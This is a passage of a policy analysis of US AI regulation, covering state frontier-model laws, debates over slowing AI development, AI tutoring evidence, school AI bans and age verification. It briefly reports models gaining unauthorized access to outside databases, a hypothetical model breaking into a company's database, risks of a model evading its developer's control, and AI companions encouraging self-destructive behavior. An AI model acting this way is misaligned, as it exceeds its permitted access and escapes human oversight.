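A third option is to regulate large developers as companies, much as governments supervise banks and insurers. A paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that this suits fast-changing products better than rules for particular models or uses. A supervisor could examine how a company manages risk across all its work, including models it has not released. California already takes this approach partly, by using a revenue threshold that takes account of a company's size as well as the power of its models.

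The choice between regulating models and regulating their uses also affects which state laws a federal law would override. The June draft would have overridden state laws on model development, and the American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, questioned where development ends and deployment begins. If a state required the maker of hiring software to test it for bias before selling it, the maker would call that a rule on development, while the state would call it a rule on hiring. Judges would have to decide if the federal statute were vague.

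### What the three frontier laws require

In *Regulating the Frontier*, his October report for AEI, Bailey describes state laws on AI models, which are built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. He calls mandated transparency "the right starting point", meaning that developers must publish safety plans and report incidents but aren't told how to build their models.

California passed the first of these laws, SB 53, in September 2025. It addresses catastrophic risks from models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, summarizes the threshold for catastrophic risk as harm to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage. These risks include a model helping someone make biological weapons or evading its developer's control.

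Every developer of such a model must publish a report when it releases a new one. Large developers must also publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and protect the model from theft. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains.

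The version of New York's RAISE Act that passed the legislature in June 2025 would have banned the deployment of models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). The final law is less strict and much closer to California's. Illinois followed in mid-2026 with SB 315, which adds a mandatory outside audit for large developers. Advocates had sought audits in New York and California but failed to get them.

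| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enacted | September 2025 | December 2025, amended March 2026 | Mid-2026 |
| Usual deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Yes |

California and Illinois shorten the deadline to 24 hours when there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. A company operating in all three states could adopt the shortest deadlines and commission the Illinois audit, which would cost little compared with training a frontier model. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks and includes bills in Michigan and Massachusetts in it.

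### Bailey's case for transparency

Bailey's main reason is that AI "changes faster than prescriptive rules can track". A statute that names a particular safety test may be out of date before anyone enforces it. Under SB 53, a developer can replace a weak test with a better one and publish the change.

He also values these laws because they hold developers to their safety commitments. A company can quietly drop a voluntary promise when a competitor releases a better model, but it can be penalized for breaking a promise in a framework that the law requires it to follow.

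The weakness is that companies write their own frameworks, so a developer that promises little has little to violate. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law sets no minimum safety standard and provides no outside verification. It quotes the expert report that Newsom commissioned before the law passed, which found that "transparency alone is insufficient".

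Incident reporting rules have a similar gap. In *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, LaRoche (2026) points out that state laws require developers to report incidents but don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence they must keep. If a model broke into another company's database and the developer had deleted the logs showing how, a prompt report would be of limited use.

The Illinois audit addresses part of the first objection, since an outsider can check whether a developer follows its plan, but it doesn't ensure that the plan is good. Bailey's phrase "starting point" at least leaves room to add requirements later, and Congress will have some evidence from Illinois on whether audits are worth their cost.

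### Whether this is still light-touch regulation

The frontier laws fit the definition of light-touch regulation poorly, because legislators passed them to prevent catastrophes that had not happened rather than to address demonstrated harms. Some of the dangers are now better documented. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), first published by the Carnegie Endowment, notes that models have exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. Those incidents fall far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

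The laws are light in how they work, though. They don't require a license, and California and New York leave the choice of safety measures largely to the developer. The laws also supply information that the light-touch approach needs, because a legislator who waits for evidence of harm depends on someone to report it, and developers have reasons to keep embarrassing incidents private. GovAI describes SB 53 as a way to generate such evidence while policymakers decide what else to do.

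Bailey's position therefore departs modestly from the strict definition, and a light-touch advocate has good reason to accept it. The Illinois audit goes somewhat further. Newsom's shutdown power and the commerce secretary's power to suspend a model go much further, since both would let officials stop a product before it had caused a catastrophe.

### The dispute over slowing down

In September 2026 the debate shifted from disclosure to the pace of AI development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for AI companies to "pace the frontier". The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) discusses new commitments from the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies. AEI's scholars responded in quite different ways.

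In *Should Governments Regulate an AI Model Development Slowdown?*, Howell (2026) told AI leaders to "look within for solutions" instead of passing the problem to politicians. This is consistent with her later article on industries that use AI, because developers control how fast they train new models but have much less control over what a hospital does with one.

A company that slows down alone may lose customers to one that doesn't, and Amodei warned that commercial incentives could produce a race to the bottom. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) takes this as a reason not to trust the industry to restrain itself, noting that Amodei's concern had not delayed Anthropic's stock market listing. Amodei had compared independent monitoring of Anthropic to bank supervision, and Karpf replies that bank supervisors matter because governments can impose serious penalties.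 Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, also rejects reliance on the industry in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (Wheeler, 2026).

A joint slowdown would solve the problem of acting alone, but an agreement among competitors to hold back products could violate antitrust law. The companies might therefore need the government's permission, though Howell wants them to act without it.

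In *AI Techno-Panic Finds a Home in the Abundance Movement*, Pethokoukis (2026) addressed a more drastic proposal, a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. He traced such calls to an aversion, found across the political spectrum, to the risk and disruption that come with technology-driven capitalism. He had long held that progress involves risk. Introducing an interview with Howell, he wrote that innovation "always requires a leap of faith" (Pethokoukis and Howell, 2024).

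Dislike of disruption may explain why some people support a ban, but they could still be right that nobody knows how to control a superintelligent system. Lorica's objection is more practical. A ban on self-improving AI would have to specify whether a developer may use a coding agent to improve its training software, or let the agent run experiments and pick the best results. He doubts that anyone could tell what the ban prohibited without a clear definition. The same objection applies to Newsom's proposed cap.

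Hal Brands, a historian who writes on foreign policy at AEI, was more open to slowing down. In his commentary *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026), he argues that if the United States is considering a pause or a slower pace, it must make a serious effort to secure reciprocal restraint from China. On this view, a slowdown is a matter for governments, because no American company can negotiate Chinese restraint.

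Brands's condition is hard to meet. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. If so, the two goals in Brands's title conflict, because the more firmly an agreement protects the American lead, the less reason China has to sign it. Salib proposes that the United States be ready to threaten China with "throttling", or being held back, and give up that threat in exchange for a mutual deal on pacing. That could make refusal worse for China, but the slowdown would then depend on Beijing believing the threat.

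### Signs of influence

AEI's scholars have had little visible influence on the preemption debate. In testimony to the House Judiciary Committee, Frazier cited an August 2025 article by Brands on how the United States could lose the AI race to China. This barely meets the citation test, because the footnote supports a point about competition with China, a common argument for preemption, and doesn't draw on any AEI proposal for overriding state laws. Congress has not passed a preemption law, so there is also no statute to check for a scholar's ideas.

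The frontier laws are a better test of adoption. Bailey's report could not have influenced them, because all three states had acted before it appeared. Rinehart criticized the RAISE Act before New York weakened the bill, but the final text moved toward California's SB 53, so New York's drafters already had a model and did not need one from Rinehart.

Bailey's report could still affect federal law. If a later amendment to the FRONTIER Act adopted one of his distinctive proposals, that would be evidence of his influence. The Act's existing reporting duties are not, because its text was public by October 23, the day after the report came out.

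## AI in schools and the protection of children

Bailey wrote about AI in schools before he turned to frontier models. In *AI in Education* (2023), he compared the new chatbots to the interactive book in Neal Stephenson's novel *The Diamond Age*, which talks to a young girl and adapts its lessons to her. He also warned about cheating, bias, loss of privacy and children turning to chatbots in place of friends. In October 2025, he testified to the Senate committee that handles education. By then he could cite studies, and he brought a list of requests for Congress.

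His testimony is relevant to three questions that people often confuse: whether AI tutoring helps students learn, whether schools should adopt it now, and what government should do. Answering one well doesn't settle the others, because a tutor that works in a college physics course may be wrong for third graders, and a tool that is worth buying may not need a federal rule.

### What Bailey told the Senate

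Bailey argued that AI spreads expertise itself, whereas books and websites only store knowledge that people must interpret. A student stuck on fractions could ask AI to explain them through cooking or music. Teachers could have AI draft lesson plans, translate materials and summarize students' progress. He cited research from several countries in support.

| Study | Setting | Result, as Bailey reported it |
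|---|---|---|
| Harvard Business School tutor bot | 930 accounting students | Midterm grades rose modestly from the year before |
| Harvard physics tutor | One college course | Twice the learning gains of a traditional class |
| Tutor CoPilot | Randomized trial, 1,800 students | Mastery rose 4 percentage points, or 9 for students of lower-rated tutors |
| Rori, Ghana | Math tutor, one hour a week | Gains worth an extra year of math, for $5 a student |
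| GPT-4 tutoring, Turkey | Field experiment, 1,000 high school students | Math performance rose by up to 127% |
| Bridge | More than 700 tutoring conversations | GPT-4's replies rated 76% better when they followed expert teachers' methods |

These results measure different things. The business school compared its students with the previous year's class, so an easier exam could explain the rise. Tutor CoPilot advised human tutors rather than replacing them. Bridge rated the quality of replies, which does not show whether students learned.

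The Turkish figure needs the most care because it describes practice sessions in which students could use the AI tutor. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, who ran the experiment, also gave an exam without AI. Students who had used the tutor did about as well as classmates who had practiced without AI, and those who had used an ordinary chatbot did 17% worse. Bailey did mention the researchers' warning that lasting learning required safeguards against over-reliance.

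Some of Bailey's other evidence came from interested parties. He cited Brisk Teaching, which sells AI tools to schools, for a claim that its product saves teachers ten hours a week. In a survey by Gallup and the Walton Family Foundation, which Bailey advises, teachers who used AI weekly estimated that it saved them nearly six hours a week. He also praised Zearn, a math program, and disclosed that he sits on its board. A randomized trial supports Zearn, but Bailey described the company as still adding AI, so the trial offers little evidence about the AI features.

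He warned that students who hand over the hard thinking to AI miss the "productive struggle" that learning requires, and that teachers who rely on it may lose some of their own judgment. His most serious warning was about AI companions, chatbots that people use for friendship or emotional support, some of which had encouraged self-destructive behavior. He was more hopeful about cheating, which he thought could lead schools to use more oral defenses and in-class demonstrations.

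### Whether AI tutoring helps students learn

When Bailey testified, there was almost no good evidence from American schools on the effects of AI. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026), a review for Stanford University of the research available that month, found strong evidence of cause and effect in 20 of more than 800 papers. None of the 20 tested an AI tool for students in an American school.

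An update in November by Walker, Fesler and colleagues, also called *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), raised the number of studies that met the reviewers' standard to 52, out of 1,686 papers collected. Five of the new studies tested student tools in American schools. Of the 868 papers added since the first review, 201 were randomized trials or close substitutes, and only 32 met the standard. A language model did the first screening, so the reviewers may have missed some good studies.

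Students seem more likely to learn when they use AI to understand material than when it does the work for them, though neither use helps consistently. Brazilian undergraduates with AI finished a presentation faster but did worse on a surprise test of the concepts. Data from an American math platform show a similar pattern. After ChatGPT appeared, students spent less time on practice problems they could easily paste into a chatbot than on graph problems they couldn't. On supervised tests, they then did relatively badly on the kind of problem they could paste.

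AI has a better but still mixed record as a study aid. American high school students who learned from an interactive AI tool outscored those who used a digital textbook, both immediately and several days later. Other trials found no benefit over ordinary materials. Some gains lasted up to a week, but nobody yet knows whether they last much longer. Schwartz (2026) reported on the review for Education Week in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* and noted that nearly all the promising uses came with caveats.

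Two of the newer findings weaken Bailey's case. He put some hope in models built for education, such as Google's LearnLM, which can follow an instruction not to give away the answer, but Walker and colleagues found that educational tools don't always beat general chatbots. He also took Tutor CoPilot as evidence that AI can close the gap between novice and expert educators, but a later study found that a broader AI assistant for teachers lowered achievement among the students of weaker teachers. This may be because teachers need expertise to judge and adapt the assistant's suggestions.

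His claim about teachers' time holds up better. But students may lose motivation when they know a teacher used AI, according to Meltzer (2026) in *AI-generated lesson plans save teachers time. Just don’t let the kids know*.

Summaries of the research can be much more favorable. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) describes an audit of 39 papers that each pool the results of many studies. All 39 favored AI in education, but the auditors found serious flaws in this body of work. The better evidence, much of it from colleges, supports the claim that some AI tools help some students for a short time, which is narrower than Bailey's claim.

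### Whether schools should adopt it now

On September 2, 2026, New York City suspended students' use of generative AI through eighth grade. The rule affects nearly 600,000 students, about two-thirds of the city's enrollment, according to *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?* (Klein, 2026). According to the SmarterArticles blog post *Three Years to Adopt, One Summer to Undo* (2026), the suspension lasts one year, and parents at a Los Angeles school board committee meeting the same day learned that the district had already blocked generative AI for every student.

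Both bans have gaps. Ross (2026) points out in *What Do the NYC and LAUSD AI Moratoriums Mean* that New York still allows controlled pilots in high schools and that Los Angeles mainly restricts the devices it owns. Companies also keep adding AI to ordinary software, and in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, Klein (2026) doubts that a district can switch it all off. Both districts had blocked ChatGPT once before, within weeks of its release, but were reconsidering by the following summer, according to Mills Rodrigo (2026) in *America’s Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*.

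Before these bans, *Time for a Pause* (2024), a brief for the National Education Policy Center at the University of Colorado Boulder, urged schools to stop adopting AI until lawmakers had established public oversight. Otherwise, Williamson, Molnar and Boninger wrote in the brief, students and teachers would become "involuntary test subjects", and private companies would gain control over decisions that belong to the public. They also feared that schools could not remove AI later without dismantling the systems that depended on it. New York and Los Angeles withdrew student chatbots quickly, which suggests that this fear is exaggerated for tools students use directly, though software that handles grading or scheduling would be harder to remove.

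In testimony eleven months before the bans, Bailey argued for moving sooner. Only 35% of high school seniors were proficient in reading and 22% in math, and he thought traditional reforms alone could not fix that. He wanted pilots, experiments, and teacher training.

The evidence doesn't clearly favor either side. Students lose little from a year without AI if the tools have no proven lasting benefit. But a school ban removes supervised use, while students can still use chatbots at home, where it is easiest to have AI do their homework. Langreo (2026), in *Harvard Taps 5,000 Studies to Show How AI Helps or Hinders Learning*, reports that AI's effects can vary with a child's age and the skills the child is developing. That is a reason to prefer New York's grade limit to a rule for all students, though studies of undergraduates can't show where the limit should be.

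Schools can't wait for proof about every product, because a tool may have changed by the time researchers publish, as *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools* observes. New York's high school pilots could help if the city compares similar classes with and without AI, then tests all the students without it.

### What government should do

Bailey asked Congress for research, better measurement and disclosure. Federal agencies would fund independent evaluations and set up "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies test products in real settings and publish the results. Agencies would also bring teachers and developers together to write benchmarks for teaching, since existing ones mostly test whether a model answers correctly. One benchmark would check whether the AI can identify why a student wrote that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5, which is that the student added the tops and bottoms separately rather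 than making a slip in arithmetic. Another would check whether the AI withholds an answer that the student could reach with effort.

He also said developers of widely used systems "should be required" to publish their model specifications, which set out how a model is meant to behave. Companies might report what changes when a system detects a minor and how it responds to talk of suicide. He was less definite about how to achieve transparency, since he also listed voluntary commitments and industry standards as options.

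Brad Littlejohn of American Compass, a conservative think tank, would go much further by barring companies from selling AI products to school districts using federal funds until the companies met federal standards for safety, transparency and teaching. His twelve principles for those standards include limits on screen time, a way for parents to opt out, and chatbots that seem less human.

Littlejohn's reasoning challenges the light-touch approach's reliance on markets. He argues that companies do well by giving customers what they already like, while a teacher's job is to change what children like. A product that keeps a class happily occupied can therefore sell even if nobody learns much. He points to the last wave of school technology, which had put 40 million Chromebooks into education by 2020, and to the fall in test scores since. He sees the low scores as a warning about screens, whereas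 Bailey sees them as a reason to try AI.

Littlejohn concedes that the timing doesn't prove screens caused the decline. He cites a review of 126 studies, which found that giving students more access to computers did not raise their scores. The review also found "enormous promise" in software that lets students build particular skills at their own pace, especially in math, which is close to what Bailey has in mind.

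The two men agree that AI should make students think and that government should fund research. They disagree about whether companies must have their products certified before selling them. Certification would require an accepted test of good teaching, which Bailey says is missing. An updated model might also need to be certified again. Under either plan, Congress would have reason to pay for the benchmarks first.

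### Age checks and privacy

A company can give children a safer chatbot only if it can tell which users are children. Checking ages may mean collecting personal data from all users, including adults. That makes age verification a hard case for light-touch regulation, because there is evidence of harm to children online but the remedy can also cause harm.

Tews (2025), in *Age Verification Laws vs. Parental Controls*, opposed broad age-verification mandates on device makers, app stores and websites. She argued that collections of government IDs and biometric data could leak, and that children could get around the checks with shared accounts or VPNs, which disguise a user's location. She cited a finding by France's data protection agency that no existing system was accurate, easy for everyone to use and protective of privacy. She preferred giving parents better tools and teaching children about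 the risks.

Tews also predicted that such laws would fail on First Amendment grounds, but she was wrong about pornography. In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*. States can now require proof of age for material that is obscene to minors, as Vance (2026) explains in *Laws to Protect Children*, and 25 states had age-verification laws in force by January 2026. The Ethics and Public Policy Center welcomed the "new constitutional clarity" in its blueprint, *American Style Age Verification* (2025). The ruling does not decide whether a state may require the same proof for social media or a homework chatbot.

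Later events better support her privacy warning. In September 2026 Techdirt, a technology site strongly opposed to age checks, reported a breach at an identity-verification company that exposed 153 million scans of driver's licenses. Checking ages could also lead websites to violate federal privacy law, which requires those it covers to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. In January the Federal Trade Commission held a workshop on how the law interacts with age checks, and the transcript, FTC (2026), describes verifiable parental consent as a recurring theme.

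Parental controls have weaknesses too. A child can get around them by borrowing a friend's phone, and they offer the least protection to children whose parents are least attentive. Cryptography may eventually ease the conflict between age checks and privacy by letting a phone prove that its owner is over 18 without revealing a name or birth date, but few services use such methods yet. Until they do, a legislator who shares Tews's concern could limit mandatory checks to the best-documented dangers and forbid companies from keeping the data.

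Tews (2026) returned to the subject in *Can We Verify Age Without Giving Up Our Privacy?*, where she hosted Scott Vien, Harry Oppenheimer and Paul Lekas. Her guests' views are not necessarily her own.

### An order and a report on the same day

On April 23, 2025, the White House issued an executive order on AI education that created a task force to plan teacher training, student competitions and funding for AI projects. The same day, AEI published a report on AI education by Bojan Tunguz, a data scientist. Tunguz and a co-author wrote in a post, *AI Has Invaded the Classroom* (2025), that the report "closely aligns" with the White House initiative.

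The report and the order came out on the same day, so officials could not have read the published report before writing the order. Officials may have seen a draft, or Tunguz may have heard what was coming, but the shared date is not evidence of either. Tunguz and the officials may simply have agreed. The report fails the adoption test because of this timing and because teacher training is too common an idea to trace to one author. A dated draft in an official's files would change that assessment.

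Tunguz's post also proposed small credentials that AI-run tests would keep up to date, which is a more distinctive idea. If the task force later adopted it, that would be stronger evidence of his influence.

Some of what Bailey asked the Senate for had already been proposed, including the sandbox, which he credited to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and a bill from Senator Cruz. If a federal agency adopted his detailed benchmarks for teaching, they would be easier to trace to him. Tews had advised legislators against broad age checks, but states have required age checks for pornography and the Supreme Court has allowed them.
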